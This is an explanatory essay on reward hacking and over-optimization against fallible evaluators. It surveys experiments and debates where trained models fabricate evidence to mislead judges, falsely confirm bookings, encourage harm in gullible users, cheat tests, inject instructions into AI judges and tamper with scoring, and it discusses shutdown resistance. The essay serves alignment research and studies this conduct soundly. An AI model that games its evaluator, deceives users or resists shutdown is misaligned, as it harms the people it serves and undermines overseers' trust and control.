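Developers can reduce these errors by giving evaluators more time, better tools or help from other models. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a model's help protects against outputs that would fool a person working alone, but not against those that fool both the person and the model.

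### Policies that do not aim at the score

The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a different objection in 2022. He argued that an agent searches for flaws in a grader only if its goal is to get high grades, and that an agent with other goals has no reason to do so.

He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work. As he gets cleverer, he notices what sways her judgement, and eventually looks for words or gestures that would make her approve of anything. The other child cares about working hard. He may misjudge how much a plan would help him learn, but he doesn't look for plans that would deceive him, because being deceived would not help him learn.

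Turner argues that the second child's values don't have to withstand every possible plan. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun may choose badly because of the optimizer's curse, but his mistake is likely to be small because he considers only a few ordinary plans. If he searched through every possible plan, he would probably pick one that merely exploits a quirk in his judgement. Turner advises against building agents that need a flawless grader, since he doubts that anyone can build such a grader.

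One critic replied that the same difficulty returns in giving an agent its values. Suppose developers want an agent to value diamonds and reward it whenever it appears to have made some. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, they may teach it to value the pictures. Likewise, the mother might raise a child who values challenges and enrols in ever harder courses while his grades get worse. People still choose which behaviour to encourage, so their errors can end up in the agent's values. The critic concluded that a fair comparison has to count errors in teaching values as well as errors in grading plans.

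Turner answered that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. A person who lost one of the many habits that make up a love of sweets would still love sweets. But a single badly overrated plan can ruin an agent that searches for the highest grade. The critic agreed about the missing habit, but replied that an agent that values the wrong thing, such as pictures of diamonds, will pursue it with all its ability. The critic added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as its flaws are too hard for the agent to find.

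Others questioned whether an agent with its own values would avoid exploiting the flaws in those values. Many designs for game-playing agents use a network to estimate how good a situation is and a search procedure to find actions that lead to the situations it rates highest. Such a search favours situations that the network overrates, even if the network's estimates are the closest thing the agent has to values. A defender of Turner's view replied that a capable agent also chooses what to think about. If training rewarded it for making diamonds, it would have learned to think about geology and manufacturing, and would have no particular reason to look for objects it might mistake for diamonds. He accepted that an agent could exploit the flaws in its own values but denied that it necessarily would.

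His reply is plausible for deliberate searches, but an agent can also exploit a flaw without meaning to. Suppose it looks for cheaper ways to make diamonds and finds one that leaves impurities in them. It then has to decide how impure a diamond can be. If its idea of a diamond is slightly too generous, a search for savings will tend to lead it to stones that its makers would reject. The agent would regard this exploit as an improvement in efficiency.

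Turner's objection is about what a trained agent tries to do. He said he was not criticising the use of a grader in training, and he proposed rewarding a model for collecting diamonds so that it would come to value them. The argument about evaluators still holds in a weaker form, because training rewards whatever scores well, regardless of what the policy intended. If a policy tries to write a correct proof but makes a subtle mistake that the rater misses, it gets the same reward as for a correct proof. Best-of-n could select that proof even if the policy had no aims.

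The stronger claim that every policy trained on scores comes to search for the evaluator's worst flaws needs evidence about what the policy has learned to pursue. Training may produce a policy that pursues correct proofs, one that pursues the rater's approval, or something less clear. Each false approval makes a policy that pursues approval somewhat more likely if it was earned by appealing to the rater at the expense of the proof.

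The difference affects which errors training can reach. A policy whose goal is to do the task well will reach the errors it makes by accident and those that training leads it to in small, rewarded steps. It would almost never write the nine-digit number that the faulty test program accepts. If it had access to the program, a policy whose goal is to pass the test might open it and read the number there.

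## What experiments show about evaluators under optimization

Experiments can test whether training makes an evaluator's mistakes more common. If the argument is right, the mistakes exist before training, their share grows during training, and true quality suffers. To check all three, researchers need a better measure of quality than the evaluator's own scores. Such a measure is easy to get when a question has an answer key and hard to get otherwise. Much of the precise evidence therefore comes from experiments on reward models, in which a larger model's scores can stand in for true quality.

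### Reward models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. As they relaxed the KL penalty, the reward model's predicted rating kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The reward model apparently gave high scores to triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

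Human readers could see that such summaries were bad, so the study detected the reward model's errors in predicting human judgement. It could not detect a summary that fooled the readers too, because it measured quality by their preferences.

Gao and colleagues could measure the curve much more closely because they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. The reward models they optimized against had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true score was close to

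$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. A larger β means that the gain turns into a loss sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Under the formulas, the gain peaks well before it vanishes. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and vanishes at twice that d, or four times the divergence. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. In this example, best-of-n could lose part of its gain, but no developer could make enough draws to lose all of it. For reinforcement learning, the gain vanishes at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.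 Long training runs can reach such divergences more easily than best-of-n can, because each update starts from where the last one stopped.

More data and larger reward models gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

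In the earlier notation, a reward model's score is q + b + m, where q is true quality, b is the raters' persistent error, and m is the reward model's own error in predicting the raters. In these experiments b is zero because the model that supplied the labels also defined the truth, so the eventual decline in true score came entirely from m. Even a perfect judge would not prevent such a decline if the reward model learned from too few of the judge's decisions.

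How many decisions are enough? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. If a fraction p of all outputs is relevant to a given task, the comparisons tell the policy something about roughly 2pM relevant outputs on average, and it can do no better than pick the best of these. A divergence budget of K nats limits the gain separately. Together the two limits give

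$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If 2pM is 1,000, the gain cannot exceed 3.7σ, even with a budget above 6.9 nats. Doubling that limit would take about a trillion relevant outputs instead of 1,000. More data helps, but with diminishing returns, and a developer who keeps increasing the divergence without collecting much more data mainly adds risk.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth explained 97–99% of the variation in their results, including when they added random noise to the labels. In the theory, the limit is also the same for noisy labels as for perfect ones.

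Methods without a reward model, such as direct preference optimization, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality follows the same formula for them as for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse. The study treated GPT-4's preferences as the true measure of quality, so its results include any biases GPT-4 has.

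### Human judges

These experiments do not show whether training also makes people's own mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to difficult problems.

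The rewards used in training approximated human approval. For the reading task, one reward model learned from ratings of answers to similar questions and another from general chatbot comparisons. For the programming task, a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which policy had written them. The reading task had 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes for each answer. The programming task had ten judges, all students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each answer and could run the programs. Judges earned more money for correct judgements. The table's false-approval rates cover only questions that the policy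 got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

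Before training, people already approved 30–47% of the wrong outputs, and training multiplied this rate by about 1.5 or 1.6. The study therefore shows a common mistake becoming more common, but not whether an error found once in 1,000 outputs would spread in the same way. Training barely changed the policies' accuracy.

The judges made more mistakes after the policy was trained, even though they tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, 71–90% of the judges made more mistakes after training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. With the ratings for the reading task, the judges did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers.

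Wen and colleagues also found that the trained reading policy produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. In one case, the judge cited made-up economic statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming policy produced programs that were harder to read and avoided the errors people usually look for. Some wrong programs passed every test that a judge wrote. The judges' tests had played no part in training, but the policy had learned to pass simple tests, so its wrong programs also misled people who relied on such tests.

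For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for these experiments (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them off after 482. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward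 model couldn't recognise it, the policy could increase its reward almost only by making more persuasive arguments.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with general comparisons, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The policy also ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

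Their results only partly support their explanation that the missing text alone caused the original failure. When they cut the text again while keeping the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, but the small fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

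*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that many companies also truncate texts because they lack computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check long documents. Time pressure is a good reason to study a reward model that can't check the passage, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, which a developer would normally want to avoid.

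The critique weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, but it does not show that people are safe from it. The critics did not repeat the human tests, so nobody knows how often people would approve the remaining wrong answers of the policy that reached 72%. They also re-ran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result therefore holds up better than the reading result, although it depends on only ten judges and has weaker statistical support (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for the reading task).

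The dispute also relates to the table of top marks, where most selected outputs were bad when good ones were very rare. Once Chandna and colleagues made good answers reachable, the same kind of training produced them.

### Feedback from users

Users who rate a chatbot's answers are also evaluators, and the chatbot often has information about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, sorted them into liked and disliked, and trained the model to produce more of the liked kind.

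The simulated users were designed to have weaknesses. Some wanted encouragement for harmful habits and rated the model well if it agreed. Others asked it to book a ticket, which it had to do with a faulty booking tool, and reacted badly when it admitted the error. They could not see that the booking had failed, so a false confirmation got a good rating. At the start, the model behaved almost entirely well, except in some sessions of advice on risky choices and in its tendency to agree with users' political opinions. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage drug use and violence and to report bookings it never made.

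In one set of therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users gullible and gave the model background information about each user. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Harmful outputs were almost absent before training and became common exactly where the evaluator rewarded them.

Averages would hardly reveal such a change when only 2% of users are gullible. If someone read 100 random conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a gullible user. If the model went from encouraging one gullible user in 1,000 to encouraging all of them, its behaviour towards those users would move by at least 6.9 nats, but the average over all users could move by as little as 0.14 nats. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the change either, as the model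 trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original.

Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking task, the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to discourage people from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to detect.

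The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify and target a small group of exploitable evaluators, but not how many such users exist or how real users would respond. Williams and colleagues wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. Paid raters are also harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

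Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Results from automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

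The case shows that a real developer can overlook this kind of failure while its usual measurements improve. It is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish how often the model flattered users before and after each one. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. They doubt only that we can learn much from the reading experiment about training on paid raters' judgements.

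### Evaluators with planted flaws

Researchers can be sure an error existed before training if they put it there themselves. The tests with noisy verifiers did this for arithmetic, and *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* did it for a simple version of the word game Codenames. In the game, a policy based on Llama-2-7B sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses before the bad one.

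The overseer predicts this number, and its prediction is the reward. The researchers gave the overseer three different flaws and trained a separate policy with each.

| Overseer | True score after training | Overseer's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Ignores two good words | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| Ignores two bad words | 2.78 | 4.22 |
| Underrates the danger of two bad words | 2.69 | 4.26 |

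The overseer that ignored good words sometimes scored a clue too low, which did little harm. The overseers that ignored or underrated bad words sometimes scored a clue too high, and they ended up overestimating the policy by about 1.5 words per game. This fits the arithmetic experiments, in which false approvals did more damage than false rejections. In these runs, the true score levelled off while the overseer's score kept rising, so the policy still ended better than it started but improved less than it would have without the flaw.

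Help from a critic model made up for one kind of flaw in the overseer but not the other. The researchers trained the critic to point out bad words that the program might guess too early. With its help, an overseer that ignored two bad words did exactly as well as one without flaws, because it no longer had to find the bad words itself. The policy's true score was 2.95, and the overseer judged 91% of games correctly. An overseer that underrated certain bad words still misjudged how dangerous they were, even when the critic named them. With that overseer, the policy scored only 2.60, and the overseer's accuracy was 72%.

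The game is much simpler than real oversight, and its flaws are cruder than human ones. A person who misses a problem may also misjudge it when a critic points it out, so critics may help people less than they helped here.

### Tasks with no good answer

If a task is impossible, every solution that the evaluator accepts is bad, however rarely the evaluator makes a mistake. This is the case p = 0 in the formula for tied top marks, e/(e + p), where p is the share of good outputs.

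Bowkis and colleagues quote two figures for such tasks from system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues present these as the extreme case of a general tendency for such behaviour to get worse as tasks get harder.

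The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also count what the models did, not what an evaluator approved. An attempt to cheat leads to a false approval only if it succeeds, and a false claim does so only if someone believes it. Without comparable figures from before training, we can't tell how much of this behaviour came from training.

An impossible task has a good output if the evaluator accepts an honest report that the task can't be done. A person can give credit for such a report, but a test suite that only runs programs can't. If the evaluator accepts these reports and can tell which tasks are impossible, training on impossible tasks would reward honesty. An evaluator who can't tell might also reward a policy for giving up on tasks that are only difficult.

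### Exploitation that did not appear

Besides the leaky test suites described earlier, several experiments found less exploitation than one would expect from the argument. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and expected the larger one to exploit the reward model sooner. Both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same. The larger policy had less to gain because it started out better. However, a fivefold difference in size is small by current standards, and neither policy could reason about its evaluator as later models can.

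Some earlier papers had suggested that manipulation would be worst in systems trained for long-term results. Williams and colleagues optimized the model's ratings over as many as ten steps, but found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. Training was unstable at that length, and they took this as a sign that their method was not good enough at optimizing over many steps.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how many of a reward model's errors ordinary training finds. They trained a policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results, then counted how often the reward model preferred the policy's answer to an alternative while a much larger model, treated as the ground truth, preferred the alternative. This happened on about 8% of 128 prompts. Answers that the reward model scored above average but that were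 among the worst 5% by the ground truth were rarer, at 1–3%.

The reward model had far more errors than this. A second policy, trained to find answers that the reward model overrated, succeeded on at least 99% of the prompts. The researchers chose the most promising of its four attempts at each prompt, but the extra attempts alone can't explain such a large difference. The word game showed a smaller difference of the same kind. When the researchers also rewarded the policy for lowering the true score, the overseer that ignored two bad words still gave it 4.00, but the policy's true score was 1.73, compared with 2.78 after ordinary training.

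In both experiments, training for high scores left many of the evaluator's worst errors unused. It reinforced errors that the policy happened to reach and that raised the policy's score, and it gave no advantage to a terrible answer over a mediocre one with the same score.

### Random error or bias

False approvals may increase because training amplifies a bias that most people share, such as trust in exact statistics. Training may also amplify random errors, such as when a reward model favors a feature that happened to be common among the preferred answers in its training data. More labels would help only with the random errors.

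The experiments show that either source of error is enough by itself. Williams and colleagues planted biases in their simulated users, and training exploited them. Gao and colleagues used error-free labels, and quality still eventually fell. But a reward model can have its own biases even when its labels are perfect. A small model, for example, may rely on length because it can't recognise better signs of quality. To separate such a bias from chance, researchers could train several reward models, each on a new sample of labels, and see whether they all overrate the same outputs.

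Bukharin and colleagues' search for overrated answers provides part of that test. In the experiment that produced the 8% figure, they used two reward models trained on the same labels, differing only in the random order of the data. They trained the searching policy to find answers that one model scored high and the other scored low, and it found them on almost every prompt. Those errors, at least, arose by chance in a particular training run. Because the search looked for disagreement, it could not reveal biases that both models shared.

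Human judges are harder to analyse, but Wen and colleagues report two relevant correlations from their programming task. A judge's rating had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct, and two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. If judges made their mistakes independently, the second correlation would be only 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They must therefore have been responding to some of the same features besides correctness, so a second judge would often have repeated the first one's mistake.

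This shows that the judges shared some of their errors, but not that shared errors caused the increase from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained policy's programs were also harder to read, which may have led more judges to guess. How much adding judges would help depends on how much their errors are shared. If each wrong program fooled each judge independently at the average rate, a majority of nine judges would have approved 9% of the wrong programs before training and 45% afterwards. If the same programs fooled every judge, the panel would have approved 30% before training and 48% afterwards, no better than a single judge.

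The published averages fit either explanation or a mixture of both. To tell them apart, researchers would need several people to judge each output from before and after training. They could then remove a suspected cause, such as an invented statistic, from some of the wrong outputs and see whether approval fell.

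## A search for high scores compared with a hostile adversary

Policies that researchers trained to fool a reward model succeeded on almost every prompt, while policies from ordinary training fooled it on about 8%. The reward model had the same errors in both cases, but the training objectives differed. A hostile adversary picks the output with the lowest true quality among those that pass the evaluator, while a search for high scores picks among the top-scoring outputs without regard to harm.

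A search is *effectively adversarial* towards an evaluator if the outputs it selects have about the same expected true quality as those a hostile adversary would select from the same supply, even though the search doesn't aim at harm. This is a demanding standard, because expected harm is a product:

$$\text{expected harm}=\Pr(\text{error})\times E[\text{harm}\mid\text{error}].$$

An adversary makes errors as likely and as harmful as it can. A search for high scores may make an error almost certain without changing the average harm of an error.

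### Two blind spots

Suppose a model answers questions about running a company's servers. An evaluator scores its answers from 0 to 100 and passes anything above 90. Sound answers score at most 95, but the evaluator mistakenly gives 98 to two kinds of bad answer. One flatters the reader and is useless but harmless. The other recommends a command that deletes the company's records, a loss of $1 million. Before training, the model gives the flattering answer once in 1,000 times and the disastrous one once in 100,000.

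Best-of-10,000 returns one of these two errors more than 99.99% of the time. If it breaks ties at random, the errors keep their original proportions, so it picks about 100 flattering answers for every disastrous one. The table shows the chance of selecting the disastrous answer and how it changes if one blind spot scores 98.1 instead of 98.

| Selector | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
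|---|---|---|---|
| Search, equal scores | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Search, disastrous answer scores 98.1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| Search, flattering answer scores 98.1 | 0.4% | 0.0004% | almost 0 |
| Hostile adversary, in all three cases | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

With equal scores and a million draws, the search does about a hundredth of the adversary's damage, so it is not effectively adversarial. It still raises the expected loss per answer from $10 to $9,900, because selection makes errors nearly 1,000 times as common. The average error costs about $9,900 both before and after selection.

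The search and the adversary make the same choices if the disastrous answer scores slightly higher than the flattering one, because the highest-scoring error is then also the worst. But if the flattering answer scores slightly higher, a search of 10,000 draws is less likely to pick the disastrous answer than the untrained policy was to give it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily preserve the original proportions of answers. If the answers score equally, many methods would make the flattering one even more common, because it already appears more often.

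### Choosing among near-equals

An experiment in *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* illustrates how much a hostile choice among similar scores can cost. A small language model wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a weak reward model scored them. In the hostile version, the selector maximized

$$(1-\epsilon)R_{\text{weak}}-\epsilon R_{\text{strong}},$$

where R(strong) is the score from a better judge of correctness. With a very small ε, the selector mostly follows the weak model but breaks near-ties in favour of the solution that the better judge thinks is worse. The share of correct solutions fell a long way before the weak model's score dropped noticeably. A developer who watched only that score would have had little warning.

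In this experiment, the selector was hostile, but in practice the policy is more likely to be the adversary. A hostile policy would have to write subtly wrong solutions itself, which is probably harder than picking them from a large set.

*Unexploitable search* (2025), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats a model's freedom to choose among good-looking answers as a safety problem. When researchers ask which experiments to run first, a model with a hidden aim could give sound advice but systematically leave out problems they had overlooked. The post proposes a training game to make such choices random. An opponent secretly chooses a test for harmful answers, and then the model answers. The model loses if its answer fails the test and the opponent can produce one that passes and scores about as well. If computing power is unlimited and the score only marks answers right or wrong,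 the model's best strategy is to give every top-scoring answer equally often.

Equal frequency can be less safe. If each of the two blind spots consisted of one answer, this strategy would recommend deleting the records half the time, compared with 1% for best-of-n. A commenter similarly objected that the game could make an otherwise well-behaved policy cause harm about half the time. A defender of the proposal expected harmful answers to be only a small fraction of the top-scoring ones in practice. The commenter preferred to penalize the policy for departing from what a careful person would write next, so that it would be less likely to give answers that people rarely give.

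### Whether anyone is optimizing against us

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming that things will go badly. One is that something is optimizing against us. If ten clever people check an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find one they miss. Knowing that only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous is then little comfort.

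Another reason is that we may be selecting from a space that happens to contain mostly bad options. His example is Hubinger and colleagues' claim that more training paths lead to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one. If half the models that training might find were aligned, we would have an even chance of getting an aligned one, because the process isn't biased toward the others.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, has no intent to harm anyone. Shlegeris therefore argues that if some rare models could pass through training and then kill people, the important question is how common they are, not whether they exist. He wrote the post after noticing that he had confused arguments about whether such models exist with arguments about how common they are.

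The distinction changes how to answer someone who calls a failure far-fetched. If something is optimizing against us, we can agree that the failure would be strange and still expect it. The critic would have to show that there is no such optimization, or that an adversary could not find the failure. If the options are only bad on average, we have to argue about how common the bad ones are.

Training against a fallible evaluator selects for high scores, so it often selects for the evaluator's errors. Rare false approvals are therefore not much more reassuring than they would be against an adversary. But among errors with equal scores, training does not favor the disastrous ones, as an adversary would, so it still matters how rare those are. In the server example with equal scores, disasters were rare enough among the errors to keep the risk at 1%.

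The relevant frequency is that of harmful models among the candidates that pass. A stricter evaluation can make a pass less reassuring if it rejects more of the harmless models while the harmful ones still pass. The same is true of top marks on hard tasks.

In a note to *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant warns that his argument is not only about adversaries, since any optimization drastically changes small probabilities and errors. Shlegeris cites the same post when discussing being optimized against. Garrabrant is right that a failure's original frequency can become a poor guide once selection acts, and it also matters what the process selects for, as Shlegeris says. In the server example, the search made the disastrous answer 100,000 times as common when that answer scored slightly higher, and almost eliminated it when it scored slightly lower.

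### The comparison with computer security

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, made a related comparison with computer security. A program might contain a dozen faults, none serious in ordinary use, and an attacker might find all of them and combine them to break the program. If each fault occurred independently in one run in 100, all twelve would occur together by chance once in 10²⁴ runs, so ordinary testing would almost certainly not reveal the danger.

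Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought that AI and computer security both involve an intelligent search through a very large space. The highest scores often lie in strange, extreme cases that the designers never imagined. He said he was highlighting this problem, not the possibility that AI systems might act adversarially. He thought researchers should prevent adversarial behaviour before it starts, because they would lose if they tried to outwit arbitrarily intelligent adversaries.

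Even a simple search can find cases that an evaluator wrongly counts as successes. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, a form of trial and error, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned the circuit tracks into a radio that picked up an oscillating signal from the test device and played it back. This is evidence that a search can find surprising errors without anything resembling hostility, but not that it will find the most harmful ones.

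The post *adversarial attacks and optimal control* adds a mathematical reason why protection against accidents may not protect against attacks. As designers put in more effort, the probability of a random catastrophe tends to fall exponentially, but the difficulty of a deliberate attack rises only linearly. For example, suppose a system fails only if ten coins tossed together all land heads, which happens about once in 1,000 tosses. If the designers add ten more coins, it fails about once in a million tosses, but an attacker who can turn the coins over by hand still needs at most 20 turns instead of 10.

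Best-of-n is like tossing all the coins again on each try, so each added coin doubles the number of samples it needs. Reinforcement learning can work more like turning the coins over one by one, but only if each step raises the score, as with the invented sources and quotations. An attacker who foresees the result doesn't need every step to raise the score, and will combine twelve faults even if the first eleven gain him nothing.

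### Common sense and early failures

When someone quoted Soares's comparison to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, Shah agreed that it would be better to foresee strange failures, but he gave several reasons to expect fewer disasters from them.

Shah argued that a system pursuing an explicitly represented goal would repeatedly ignore common-sense rules, and so would fail long before it reached human-level intelligence. He concluded that useful systems must learn those rules somehow, and would not behave as if they were ruthlessly pursuing one simple goal. He also expected a broad range of systems to be *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction. He thought such systems would easily learn that people do not want to die, and would avoid plans that violate this and similar constraints.

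This could help even when an evaluator has a blind spot. In the server example, a policy with common sense might know that deleting the records is bad even if the evaluator doesn't. If the two errors score the same, the policy loses nothing by avoiding the disastrous one. If the disastrous error scores higher, training rewards the policy for making it and so works against its common sense.

Shah's next reason was that a system may be uncertain about its goal. Strange, extreme outcomes tend to be good for only a few goals. Suppose a system thinks ten goals are equally likely. An extreme plan is worth 100 under one of them and −20 under each of the others, so its average value is −8. An ordinary plan worth 30 under every goal is much better. Shah added that systems that learn from human conventions would probably also learn people's aversion to risk.

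Training on one evaluator's scores does not create this kind of uncertainty, because the policy receives a definite reward for each output. The uncertainty would have to come from how developers build the system or from what the policy learns about its goals.

Finally, Shah hoped that AI systems would fail in visible ways that fell short of catastrophe, and that people would then start to look for similar dangers. The server example partly supports this hope. If the two answers score equally, the search has a 99% chance of selecting the flattering one before the disastrous one, and developers would probably notice that flattery had become common. OpenAI did notice when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

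But fixing only the visible error can make matters worse. If the evaluator learns only to mark down flattery, the disastrous answer no longer shares the top score with flattering ones. Its chance of selection rises from 1% to 9.5% with 10,000 draws, and to almost 100% with a million. An early failure is most useful if developers treat it as a sign of other errors and look for those before optimizing further.

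### When the gap closes

A search is effectively adversarial when more harmful options score higher. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that if an objective leaves out some variables, a system that optimizes it will often push those variables to extreme values. Suppose a policy divides 100 hours between new software features and backups, and the evaluator counts only the features. Every hour spent on backups lowers the score, so the highest-scoring plan includes none, and an adversary who had to divide the same hours would choose the same plan.

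An adversary with more freedom might spend some hours corrupting the records. A search for high scores would not, because it would then produce fewer features. Neglect can therefore do as much harm as hostility when the choices are limited, but it can do much less when they are not.

Soares expects a more general connection in very capable systems. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so it may resist being shut down whatever its goal is. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* describes this as an unwanted search inside a wanted one. A sufficiently clever agent that searches for ways to fetch coffee will, by default, also search for ways to prevent its own shutdown.

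The gap can also close if the policy learns to model its evaluator and has aims of its own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a stage at which a policy begins to model the evaluator as something it can manipulate rather than as fixed. It might, for example, insert instructions to an AI judge into its answer. At a further stage, the policy tampers with the system that records the results. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also predicts more exploitation from a system with *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and less from a system optimized for a goal largely independent of the evaluator's output.

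Understanding the evaluator makes its errors easier to find, but a policy that had learned both blind spots and chose answers only by score would still have no reason to prefer the disastrous answer, because both score 98. It might no longer choose between them in the original proportions, but it would not be hostile. If the policy also had a goal that deleting the records would serve, it could choose the disastrous answer every time and still get the top score.

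Even a small chance of such a policy can greatly increase the risk. Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing a policy that always gives the disastrous answer, and the risk is otherwise 1%, as in an ordinary search with equal scores. The total risk is then about 2%. If the chance of a hostile policy is 10%, the total risk is about 11%, nearly all of it from the hostile policy.

Nobody knows how likely training is to produce such a policy. Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) quotes Paul Christiano's argument that a policy that seeks influence would do well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, though Christiano said he did not know how often training would find such policies. Pace argues that partial monitoring will not make a system secure once it contains powerful adversaries. He compares it to watching prisoners in one office, which leads them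 to dig their tunnel from another.

In a comment on the post, Shah replied that developers should try to avoid creating powerful adversaries. Before such a system exists, no adversary is working against them, but a random failure in training could create one, and that failure would be hard to correct. He concluded that developers need very low failure rates even without an adversary. His reply assumes that AI capabilities grow gradually, and he said he would be much less optimistic if they grew in sudden jumps.

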